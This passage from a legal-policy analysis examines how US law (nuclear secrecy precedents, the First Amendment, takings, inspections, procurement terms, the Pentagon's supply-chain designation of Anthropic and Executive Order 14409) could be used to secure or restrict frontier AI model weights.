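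Warren gave three reasons why the newspapers' victory did not help the magazine. The Pentagon Papers described events from three to twenty years earlier, while Morland's article described a working weapon. The government had shown little harm from publishing the Pentagon Papers beyond embarrassment. Congress had passed a law that prohibited disclosing nuclear data and authorized injunctions, but no similar law for military histories.

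Judge Warren's point about embarrassment was his weakest, since Justice White had voted for the newspapers even though he was confident that publication would do substantial damage. The statute was a much better distinction, because White and Justice Thurgood Marshall had both stressed that Congress had not given the government the power it claimed. Warren added that he would have issued the injunction even without a statute, but that is harder to reconcile with the 1971 decision.

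He also said that the government had met Stewart's test, which requires that harm "surely" result from disclosure. But he found only that the article "could" let a country move faster and "could materially reduce" the time it needed. In effect, he accepted a lower probability because the possible harm was so great. A government lawyer defending secrecy for AI would need a judge to do the same, since most of the feared harms from a published model are also possible rather than certain.

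Zhang and Henderson note in *AI “Born Secret”?* that Warren was equally generous to the government about the magazine's state of mind. The Act requires reason to believe that the data will harm the United States or help another country. After finding the information dangerous, Warren more or less assumed that the editors had reason to believe this, although they had sworn that publication would do good.

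### How the case ended

In June the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, arguing that the information was already public. Officials had declassified two government reports on hydrogen bombs by mistake, and the reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos laboratory's library for several years. The government conceded that one of them contained all three concepts it was trying to protect. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* had meanwhile published articles by a reporter who had researched the subject in public libraries.

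Warren refused in a second opinion, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin in June 1979. He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain. Nobody could say whether foreign agents had seen them before librarians took them off the shelves. He dismissed the newspaper articles as too speculative and general to match Morland's account.

The injunction also made it hard for the magazine to defend itself in public. In an interview archived by the public radio network MPR (1979), Knoll complained that he could not discuss the article's contents or confirm or deny what others had printed.

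The case was on appeal when a Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter describing the bomb's design. The government then dropped the case, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc* in MTSU's encyclopedia of First Amendment law. The appeals court therefore never decided whether Warren was right. His opinion binds no other court, and he reached it at a preliminary stage on written statements. It shows that a judge may uphold a prior restraint when Congress has clearly authorised one and the harm would be catastrophic, but not that the Supreme Court would agree.

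An injunction was also a poor way to keep the secret, because it restrained one magazine while others were free to work out the same facts from library books. This weakness might matter less with model weights, because only someone with a copy can publish the weights of a particular model. Until someone steals the weights, a rule that binds the developer covers everyone who has them.

### SILEX and other private inventions

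Morland had rediscovered something that government scientists already knew and had classified, but SILEX, a way of using lasers to enrich uranium, was new. An Australian company, Silex Systems, began developing it in 1992, and in 1996 an American enrichment company, USEC, bought the rights to evaluate and develop it. Cheaper enrichment would help power plants, but it might also help a country make bomb material. In June 2001 the Secretary of Energy classified parts of the process as Restricted Data. The Energy Department described the information as "privately generated" in its notice, and the executive order on classification would not have authorized the Secretary to classify it.

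According to Secrecy News, the owners did not contest the decision, which an official described as the result of a "non-adversarial" process. They had good reason to cooperate, since a uranium company depends on the government for licences. Because they consented, no court has reviewed the most relevant precedent for frontier weights, a new and wholly private technology.

The Federation of American Scientists at first described SILEX as unique, but published a correction after the Energy Department's classification director and his predecessor recalled other cases, involving a similar laser method and some of the fusion technology of a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission published a notice instructing "any person" working on isotope separation to report when a process had been demonstrated, so that officials could advise on secrecy. A rule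 that AI developers must tell the government when a model reaches some dangerous ability would work in much the same way.

The department has since limited its own discretion. Only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify private information, and must do so in writing and notify the public. Officials may not use classification to restrain competition and must presume that basic mathematics and physics are open. Similar limits would help an AI statute in court, because judges distrust open-ended power over speech.

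Classification did not stop anyone from using SILEX. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later licensed General Electric-Hitachi to build a plant in North Carolina using the process. The owners could make money from the secret because customers would buy enriched uranium without seeing how the lasers worked. A frontier developer can similarly keep its weights on its own servers and sell the model's answers. But the example developer would have far more trouble with the staff rules than an enrichment company, because it has many foreign employees.

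### Whether a model could already be Restricted Data

Zhang and Henderson, both at Princeton, argue that the Atomic Energy Act may already apply to some AI models. If a model can produce a workable bomb design, its answer could be Restricted Data even if the model assembled the design from public sources, as Morland did. They suggest that the weights might also be secret from the moment they encode such information. If a company keeps its weights private and reliably filters the answers, only the outputs might count as secret. Companies that publish their weights cannot rely on filters, because users can remove them.

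They also think that if a developer has publicly warned that its models are getting closer to helping people build nuclear weapons, prosecutors could cite the warning as a reason to believe that releasing one would injure the country.

These are predictions, and the developer could argue that the Act covers data about weapons, not a file of numbers from which someone might extract such data. The department's rules also require it to consider whether information is already widely known, and forbid the classification director from classifying information if there is significant doubt about the need. Under those rules, the director probably could not classify a vague account of how a bomb works, but might be able to classify a detailed and accurate design.

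Even if Zhang and Henderson are right, the Act would not give a President general authority to protect AI models from theft. It would cover a model only because of what the model reveals about nuclear weapons. A model that is excellent at breaking into computer networks but contains no secret information about nuclear weapons would fall outside it. Congress would have to pass a new law to protect that model's weights.

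### Whether weights are speech

If Congress passed a statute that clearly made the weights of the most capable models secret from the moment training ends, whoever developed them, the major questions doctrine would no longer be an obstacle. A developer would have to rely on the Constitution to challenge the law.

The closest speech cases come from the 1990s, when export rules required a licence to publish encryption software on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and discuss it with colleagues. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that his source code was protected speech because programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government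 loosened its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), brought by a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it.

Mark and Scher conclude from these cases that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms and research papers but probably not weights. Engineers write algorithms in languages that other engineers can read and discuss them at conferences, but they don't discuss trillions of weights one by one. Weights are more like object code than source code because they control what a machine does.

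Mark and Scher write that the Ninth Circuit denied protection to object code in *Bernstein*, but the panel expressly declined to decide that question. They themselves raise another objection, that a court may find it impossible to separate what a language model's weights do from what they express, because the model's function is to produce language, whereas a skyscraper's lift shafts are separate from its decoration.

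A third objection is that information need not be readable to count as speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law restricting the sale of pharmacy records of doctors' prescriptions, and said that creating and distributing information is speech. Researchers who publish weights let others test their claims and study how the model works, much as scientists do when they share a large data set.

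A court could accept that model weights are speech and still allow the government to regulate them. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it, because the law was aimed at what the program did. Courts have treated computer files for making guns similarly. So Mark and Scher are probably right that the government could regulate weights, even if they are wrong that weights have no protection. The outcome would depend more on whether the law was aimed at the model's abilities or at the opinions in its output than on whether weights are speech.

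### Guarding, publishing and selling under the First Amendment

A duty to guard model weights would restrict little speech by most developers, because they already want to keep the weights secret. The rule would limit which employees could open the files, but it would not stop anyone from expressing an idea to the public. If a court applied the First Amendment at all, it would probably ask only whether the rule served an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. Preventing theft by a foreign intelligence service would easily qualify as an important interest.

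A ban on releasing weights is harder to defend because it would silence a developer that wants to publish. Congress could improve its chances in court by requiring a licence instead of banning release outright. Mark and Scher list the safeguards that courts expect of a licence to speak: clear standards, a prompt decision, review by a judge, and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Congress would also do better to define covered models by what they can do, such as find and exploit software flaws, because a law based on the views a model expresses would almost certainly fail.

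A ban on publishing research most resembles the *Progressive* case. If officials could stop the example developer's researchers from publishing a paper on training methods, a court would probably apply something like Stewart's test. Mark and Scher thought in 2025 that the government would struggle to meet that test because nobody had demonstrated destruction by AI. Today the government would point to the hacking abilities behind the June 2026 order against Anthropic. But Anthropic and the government disagreed about how dangerous those abilities were, whereas nobody in 1979 disputed the destructive power of a hydrogen bomb.

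A training method is also less directly harmful than a weapon design, because a rival who learns it still needs chips to use it. But Judge Warren issued the injunction even though he recognized that building a hydrogen bomb requires industrial capacity, so the need for chips does not settle the constitutional question. A law that kept all advanced training research secret by default would be especially vulnerable to constitutional challenge, because much of that research has nothing to do with weapons.

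A ban on selling access affects the customers as well as the company. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat text that people produce with a model as the users' own speech, and the First Amendment also protects the right to receive information. The government would cite *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred TikTok, an app used by about 170 million Americans, unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court assumed that the law restricted speech but accepted Congress's concern about foreign access to users' data. TikTok's owner could have kept the app running by selling it, but an American developer ordered never to sell access to its model would have no such option. A judge might also ask why better security would not be enough.

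### When secrecy takes property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property for this purpose. Monsanto, a chemical company, had to give the Environmental Protection Agency its test results before it could sell a pesticide. It objected when Congress let the agency use those results to judge rivals' products and publish some of the data. The Court held that whether this was a taking depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

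- Before October 1972 the pesticide law promised nothing about secrecy, so Monsanto could not reasonably have expected any. The agency could use and disclose the data without paying.
- Between 1972 and 1978 the law let a company mark data as a trade secret and barred the agency from disclosing it or using it for a rival without permission. Breaking that promise would be a taking.
- After 1978 the law warned companies how the agency would use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway had traded some of its secrecy for the right to sell the pesticide, and the government owed it nothing.

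Under this reasoning, a duty to guard weights would rarely be a taking. A trade secret is valuable because others do not have it, and the duty protects that exclusivity. The company would have to pay for guards, vetting and locked rooms, but regulation often costs businesses money without being a taking.

The answer changes if the government demands a copy of the weights. Suppose Congress required the example developer to give its model to a federal laboratory for testing and promised to keep it confidential. If officials then shared the weights with a rival developer, the company would have a strong claim for compensation, even though it still had its own copy. If Congress had warned in advance that officials might share the weights, the government would argue that the company accepted those terms by selling its model.

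The Court limited that argument in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). A federal programme required raisin growers to hand over part of their crop, and the government claimed that they had agreed to this by choosing to sell raisins. The Court replied that selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government may grant on condition that people give up constitutional rights. It distinguished *Monsanto* because pesticides are hazardous. The government would have to persuade a court that a frontier model is hazardous enough to be treated like a pesticide. It would have a reasonable chance with a model that can write working attack code, but a worse one with a model that mainly drafts emails.

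A company ordered never to sell access to its model would still own the weights and could run the model for its own purposes. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court found no taking when Congress banned the sale of eagle feathers, including those in old artefacts, because the owners could still keep, give away or exhibit them. In a 1992 case about land, the Court also said that owners of things made for sale should expect that new rules might make those things worthless.

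These cases favour the government more than a developer might expect, but a court would also weigh the size of the loss and what the company could reasonably expect when it invested. The example developer has one product. If Congress banned that model after the company had lawfully spent a large sum training it, the company would have a serious claim. The claim would be much weaker if the ban was already law when training began.

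Even a successful takings claim would normally bring money rather than an injunction, because the Court in *Monsanto* refused to block the pesticide law while the company could sue for compensation. The Takings Clause would therefore make a ban on sales expensive for the government without necessarily preventing it. This gives Congress a practical reason to impose a duty to guard instead, which would probably require no compensation.

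### Inspecting the company

Security duties do little unless someone checks compliance. Cleared contractors agree to unannounced searches, but a developer whose duties come from a statute might refuse them, and the Fourth Amendment protects business premises as well as homes.

The government's easiest course is to ask a judge for a warrant, which it can get for this kind of inspection without suspecting the company of anything. In *Marshall v. Barlow's*, the workplace safety case, the Supreme Court accepted that inspectors could get a warrant by showing that they had chosen the business under a neutral plan. An example would be a plan to visit every developer on a list once a year. The warrant requirement would then delay inspectors a little, and they would lose some surprise if the company turned them away and they had to come back with a warrant.

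Officials could demand records in writing. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court struck down a city law that made hotels show police their guest registers on the spot or face arrest. It held that a business must have a chance to take its objection to a neutral official before it faces a penalty for refusing. A developer ordered to produce its logs of who had copied the weights would be entitled to the same chance.

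In *New York v. Burger* (1987), a case about an auto junkyard, the Supreme Court set three conditions for inspecting closely regulated businesses without a warrant. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business. Warrantless inspections must be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute must also substitute for a warrant by telling owners that inspections will happen and limiting their time, place and scope.

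In *Patel* the Court said it had recognised only four industries as closely regulated, namely alcohol, firearms, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because they pose no clear and significant risk to public welfare. Frontier AI has little history of regulation, which counts against adding it. But in *Donovan v. Dewey* (1981), the mining case, the Court warned against relying on history alone, since inspectors could then never search new and dangerous industries, such as nuclear power, without a warrant. A detailed AI security statute could itself do much to make the industry closely regulated.

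The mining law also shows how Congress can draft such a power. It set a minimum number of inspections each year and required inspectors to follow published standards. If a mine owner refused entry, inspectors could not force their way in and had to seek a court order. A similar AI statute could let inspectors examine server rooms and access logs without notice but bar them from seeing the company's research notes and its customers' conversations.

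Searches of employees need separate justification. A private company can usually search employees' bags without raising a constitutional issue, but the Fourth Amendment applies if the government requires the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), federal rules required railways to take blood and urine samples from workers after serious accidents. The Court treated the tests as government searches but upheld them because of the danger to the public. Bag checks at the door of a room that holds model weights would probably be upheld on similar reasoning. Constant monitoring of all 3,000 employees' messages under a compulsory insider-threat programme would be harder to justify, since most employees cannot access the weights.

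### Notice and a hearing

The Fifth Amendment also bars the government from depriving a company of property without due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond. The amount of process a developer could claim would depend on how the law applied to it.

If Congress or an agency wrote a general rule for every developer above a certain size, no single company would have a right to its own hearing. An agency would normally have to publish a proposal and consider comments. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a major proposal and another 90 to review the final version, with a public comment period of 30 to 60 days or more in between. Mark and Scher fear that this process is too slow for AI and want Congress to waive some of these steps. Agencies can already skip comments for good cause. After the attacks of September 11, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC,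 let aviation agencies do so for a rule that took licences from pilots who posed a security risk.

If officials singled out one company, that company could demand much more procedural protection. Courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which weighs the company's interest, the risk of error without better procedures, and the government's interest in acting quickly. The best guide for national security cases is *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell its wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The D.C. Circuit held that the company should first have received notice, the unclassified evidence, and a chance to rebut it. The government did not have to disclose the classified evidence.

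A letter and a few weeks to reply in writing would probably be enough for a duty to guard. If the law covered any model trained with more than a stated amount of computing power, the example developer would have little to dispute beyond the arithmetic. If officials relied on a secret test of what the model can do, the risk of error would be greater, and the company could ask for an unclassified summary of the result and a chance to submit its own tests.

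Banning the company from selling its only model would threaten its survival, so a court would expect more procedure, perhaps an oral hearing before an official who had not proposed the ban. Mark and Scher advise Congress to define exactly when a developer acquires a right that officials cannot take away without such procedures. A company with paying customers has an established business to lose, while one that has only announced plans to train a model may have only the hope of one.

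In a real emergency, officials can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as when a city seizes spoiled food. The government would presumably have defended its June 2026 order to Anthropic on that ground. That justification is weaker for security rules that would take months to put in place.

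## Security terms attached to federal contracts, compute and land

The constitutional limits on inspections, secrecy and seizure protect a company much less when it wants something from the government, such as a contract, a lease or time on a federal supercomputer, than when the government regulates it. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel* (1940) the Supreme Court held that the government, like a private buyer, may choose whom it deals with and on what terms. For example, the army can require hygiene checks of a bakery that wants to supply a base, and the bakery can refuse and sell its bread elsewhere.

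An agency that wants to buy a frontier model can ask for guarded server rooms and vetted engineers, and the developer can decline. The agency does not need to declare an emergency or show that the model is dangerous. But the terms apply only to a company that wants the deal, and they can impose only limited requirements on the rest of its business.

One constitutional limit on these terms comes from *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013), in which the Supreme Court struck down a rule requiring groups that received federal money to fight AIDS overseas to adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may define what it pays for, but it may not use the money to control what the recipient says outside the funded programme. A clause stopping a developer's researchers from publishing work unrelated to the contract would probably raise this problem, while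 a clause about locks and access logs would not.

### The cybersecurity terms that defence suppliers accept

Most defence suppliers never see classified information. A firm that machines brackets for a fighter jet may receive drawings that are sensitive but not secret. The Defense Department protects such drawings through a standard contract clause, DFARS 252.204-7012. The clause requires the firm to follow security controls written by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it, preserve the affected systems for 90 days, and let the department examine the equipment on request. The firm must also pass the clause on to subcontractors who handle the drawings.

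These terms overlap with the cleared-contractor duties. The controls require the firm to screen people before giving them access to protected files, teach staff to recognise signs of an insider threat, and escort visitors. They do not themselves require citizenship, so the example developer could meet them without excluding a third of its staff. For years the department mostly took suppliers' word that they complied. Since November 2025 it has been phasing in a certification programme under which many suppliers will need an outside assessor's approval before they can win a contract.

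The clause covers information that the department supplies or that the firm produces for the contract. It doesn't cover a commercial model that a developer trained with its own money, even if the department is a customer.

Congress went further in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law in December 2025. Section 1513 directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI it acquires and to use its purchasing rules to make suppliers follow it. The framework must deal with insider threats, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. The technology it covers includes a model's weights (its trained parameters) and source code. Congress also asked for a progress report by June 2026.

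The provision comes closer than any of the older powers to imposing cleared-contractor duties for commercial weights. But it binds a supplier only once the supplier signs a contract containing the requirement. Its reach will also depend on whether the framework covers only the servers that answer military requests or every copy of the weights, including those that serve the public. If it covers every copy, a contract that brings in a small part of a supplier's revenue could set security rules for the whole company.

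### The vaccine mandate and the limits of procurement law

In September 2021, President Biden tried to use contracts to set a rule for whole companies by requiring many federal contractors to have their employees vaccinated against COVID-19. Federal contractors employ roughly a fifth of the American workforce, and the rule reached people who did no government work if they shared a workplace with someone who did.

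President Biden based his vaccine mandate for federal contractors on the Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949, which lets a President set policies for an "economical and efficient" system of government purchasing. He reasoned that vaccinated workers would miss fewer days, so the government's contracts would run more smoothly. Between August 2022 and January 2023, the Eleventh, Fifth and Sixth Circuits found that the challengers would probably win and kept the mandate blocked for the states and others that had sued.

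The Sixth Circuit read the Act as covering how efficiently the government buys things, not how efficiently its suppliers run their businesses. The Fifth Circuit applied the major questions doctrine and objected that the mandate governed employees' personal medical decisions. The Ninth Circuit sided with Biden in April 2023, but he ended the mandate a month later, and the court then withdrew its ruling because the case was moot. The Supreme Court never decided the question.

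An older case, *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), supports broader government authority. The D.C. Circuit let President Carter require large contractors to follow wage and price limits across their whole business, because those limits would plausibly hold down the government's own costs. The court cautioned that it was not giving the President unlimited authority. A President could similarly argue that a developer with weak security sells the government a riskier product.

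Storage rules for weights would fit that argument well, since they concern how the supplier makes and keeps what the government is buying. A rule requiring fingerprints from every employee, including a salesman who cannot open the weights, looks more like the vaccine mandate. A clause based on the 1949 Act alone would therefore be easier to defend if it covered only the people and systems that handle the weights. The Defense Department is in a stronger position under Section 1513, because Congress itself chose AI security as a subject for contract terms, which it had not done for vaccination.

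Presidents still use federal contracts to influence how companies treat their staff. Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen (2026) report in *Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge* that the Trump administration's renewed efforts to enforce employment policies through contracts have avoided further court scrutiny for now.

### Federal land and computers

The government can also attach security terms to leases of federal land. In January 2025 Biden signed Executive Order 14141, which directed the Defense and Energy Departments to lease federal sites to private companies for very large AI data centres. The companies would pay for construction and meet cyber, physical and supply-chain security standards that expressly covered model weights. They would also work with the government to assess the national security implications of models developed there.

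The offer gave developers short of land and electricity a reason to accept a security rule for model weights as a lease term, which would have required no new statute. But a company with enough data centres elsewhere could ignore the offer, and President Trump revoked the order in July 2025, before either department had signed a lease under it.

The order that replaced it speeds up permits for data centres and contains no comparable rule for weights. The Energy Department has since offered land at Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. The department can still write security terms into each lease, and as landlord it controls who enters its sites. A tenant that employs many foreign engineers would have to settle their access with the department. But those terms are negotiated, so they may differ from site to site.

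Executive Order 14363, which Trump signed in November 2025, offers access to data and computers instead of land. It set up the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme to speed up scientific research by combining federal data, supercomputers and AI models. The order requires the department to set strict cybersecurity standards for outside partners, make them follow classification and export-control rules, and vet people seeking access. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

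These terms resemble three of the cleared-contractor duties: vetted staff, controlled access and, in part, storage rules. But they mainly protect what the government brings to the partnership. If the example developer's scientists used a federal data set on a laboratory's supercomputer, the department could check who they were and what they copied. It would have no similar reason to inspect the company's commercial servers unless the partners agreed to train a model together.

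### The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic

A company can decline a contract, but the government can penalize it for refusing. Anthropic was already a cleared contractor before its contract dispute with the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. During the dispute, which led Hegseth to threaten to use the Defense Production Act, Anthropic gave up most of its limits on military use of Claude but kept those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

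On February 27, 2026, three days after that threat, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. In March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. According to the law firm Jones Walker, he signed both designation letters on the same day. The statutes share much of their wording but differ in ways that decided the two lawsuits.

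| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Defense Department purchases for national security systems | Purchasing across the federal government |
| Who creates the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, add unwanted functions maliciously, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
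| Where Anthropic sued | Federal trial court in California | D.C. Circuit, directly |
| Result | Designation set aside on August 27, 2026 | Designation upheld on September 25, 2026 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Congress enacted Section 3252 when it feared attacks on military computers through a global supply chain, and the Pentagon described the threat in its 2012 instructions as foreign intelligence services, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin held that an American company openly enforcing the terms of its contract did not fit that description.

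The government also had little evidence of a real threat. Its whole rationale came from a four-page memorandum that warned of backdoors, but Anthropic could not access or change its models once the Pentagon had installed them, and the government stopped relying on the backdoor claim. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Anthropic's chief executive about the contract, saying "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to punish Anthropic for criticising them, which violated the First Amendment, and had denied it a hearing before acting.

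The judge also rejected the wider ban. Section 3252 lets the Defense Secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military systems, but not exclude it from other agencies or make defence contractors cut all commercial ties with it. She accepted, however, that the Pentagon was "free to select the AI vendor of its choice". According to a National Law Review analysis of the two cases, the court issued a permanent injunction against the designation.

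In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it keeps control over lawful military uses. Thayer also filed a brief for the government in the D.C. Circuit. His objection explains why the Pentagon might refuse to buy Claude, but it is a weaker reason for telling contractors to stop using it for work such as a shipbuilder's accounting.

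### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result, by two votes to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that section 4713 does not require a bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, whatever the reason. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. CCIA, a technology trade association, backed Anthropic in the case, but its account of the majority's reading matches those of several law firms.

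The majority thought the Pentagon had grounds for concern. According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, Katsas wrote that a critical defence system might "fail to engage" when needed because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. The judges also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Anthropic outright instead of slowly reviewing each system that used Claude. They held that, given the need for speed, a chance to respond after the exclusion was enough.

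The majority found no causal connection between Anthropic's public advocacy and the exclusion. According to a National Law Review summary of the ruling, the Pentagon kept pursuing a deal even after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. That is fair evidence for the government, but the memorandum behind the section 3252 designation listed Anthropic's hostility "through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown, and Hegseth signed both designations on the same day.

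Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", and concluded that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. In her view, the majority left a contractor to choose between agreeing to the Secretary's demands and risking designation as a national security threat.

The wording of the two statutes gives the majority its best argument. Congress wrote "an adversary" and "subvert" in the older law, then "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018, and judges usually assume that a change of words reflects a change of meaning. But the majority's reading covers much ordinary commerce. The National Law Review summary points out that a software company able to cut off a customer for not paying its bill could "deny" the government access, another term in the statute. Henderson's reading avoids that result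 and still covers a foreign supplier that hides spyware in a router.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

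Courts rarely grant requests for full-court review, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives this one a better chance than most because of the dissent and the conflict with the California ruling. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, and the government can fairly reply that the panel's deference on national security is not unusual. Unless the full court intervenes, the section 4713 designation remains in force.

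### What the rulings imply for security terms

Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's security requirements and passed its vetting. The dispute was over what the military could do with the model. The rulings therefore do not decide what happens when a developer refuses to vet its staff or guard its weights, but they suggest an answer.

If a developer refuses a security clause, an agency can buy from someone else. Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic accepted that agencies may do this, so the government can make security a condition of its own purchases without a supply-chain designation.

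Designating a developer over weak security would in some ways be easier to defend than designating Anthropic was. If a foreign intelligence service could enter the example developer's servers and alter the model before the Pentagon received it, an adversary might sabotage a military system. That risk fits even the narrower section 3252. It also fits Henderson's reading of section 4713, since the intruder would be hostile and deceptive even though the developer was not.

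Theft is harder to fit into either statute, because a spy who copies the weights from a commercial server changes nothing in the Pentagon's copy. Officials could again argue that a stolen copy helps an enemy defeat the military's version, and section 4713 does mention extracting data. But they would have to connect the theft to how a government system works. The supply-chain laws would not be the right authority if officials worried only that a rival country would gain a powerful model.

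A designation lets the government stop buying the developer's products and keep them out of its contractors' work, but it doesn't order anyone to improve security. A designated company could leave its server room unlocked without violating either statute, and the designation would give officials no right to inspect the room.

Officials' motives would matter too. If they designated a developer over weak security a week after its chief executive had publicly criticised the administration, Lin's ruling would give the company a strong retaliation claim. Officials would have a better defence if they had applied the same written standard to every AI supplier, and the framework that section 1513 requires could supply that standard.

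### The cost of refusing

Most of Anthropic's losses may come from customers dropping its products, not from the government. Under a standard clause, FAR 52.204-30, a contractor may not provide or use a banned product "as part of the performance of the contract". An aircraft maker clearly could not use Claude to design a wing for the Air Force, but it is much less clear whether the ban covers the payroll software that its accounts department runs on Claude. According to the National Law Review summary of the D.C. Circuit ruling, some contractors are likely to remove Anthropic's products entirely to avoid having to work out the answer.

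In an April 2026 brief supporting Anthropic, the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation, a conservative group, argued that the government had imposed unconstitutional conditions on business outside the relevant contracts. Lin's rejection of the wider ban partly supports that view, though she relied on the statute. Under section 4713, the contract clause limits the ban, but the limit is vague and may discourage customers well beyond it.

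According to the Clearinghouse summary, Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The majority answered that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion. A large developer with many private customers can survive without federal business even if the loss is large, but a younger company that sells mainly to defence firms might not.

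The example developer can legally refuse every offer described here. It can decline a Pentagon contract that carries the section 1513 framework, build its data centre on private land instead of at Savannah River, and stay out of the Genesis Mission. If it does, it owes none of the six cleared-contractor duties, but it gives up federal revenue, cheap access to sites and supercomputers, and perhaps some customers among defence contractors.

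If the company accepts instead, the framework could require most of the six duties for its commercial weights: staff screening, controlled storage, an insider-threat programme and incident reporting, with outside assessors in place of government inspectors. The contract might also require it to disclose foreign owners. Its non-citizen engineers would probably fare better than under a facility clearance, because the existing cybersecurity controls require screening but not citizenship. The company could leave when the contract ended, so these duties would last only as long as it wanted the government's business.

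## Executive Order 14409 and the voluntary review of frontier models

Contract terms bind only companies that want something from the government. Under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, the government asks frontier developers to submit their newest models for testing and pays them nothing. The order does not require anyone to protect model weights. Since then, officials have created a task force and reached an accord with six companies, and some critics think developers can no longer safely refuse.

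### What the order set up

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack or defend computer networks. After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".

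The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. Suppose a company plans to give a new model to fifty banks in May to help them find security flaws in their own software. The company could ask officials whether the model is covered and, if it is, give the government access to it during April. The company and the government would also choose the banks together.

The 30-day period ends with the model's release to "other trusted partners", not to the public. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) notes that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor limits how long partners may have exclusive access. In theory, a model might never be released to the public.

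The order makes cybersecurity and "insider-risk" protections conditions on the government's access to a developer's model. The most natural reading is that they protect the company from careless or disloyal officials, whereas cleared-contractor duties require a company to protect the government's information.

The review also starts late if the concern is theft, because a spy can copy the weights as soon as training ends. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, a collection of comments from a think tank, Rosen and O'Brien note that companies often use their most capable models internally long before release. O'Brien wants the NSA to test models that companies never intend to release.

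### Why the order could not create a licence

Section 3 states that it does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This was partly a policy choice, since the order's opening paragraph criticises "overly burdensome regulation". It was also a legal necessity, because the order names no statute and relies only on "the Constitution and the laws of the United States".

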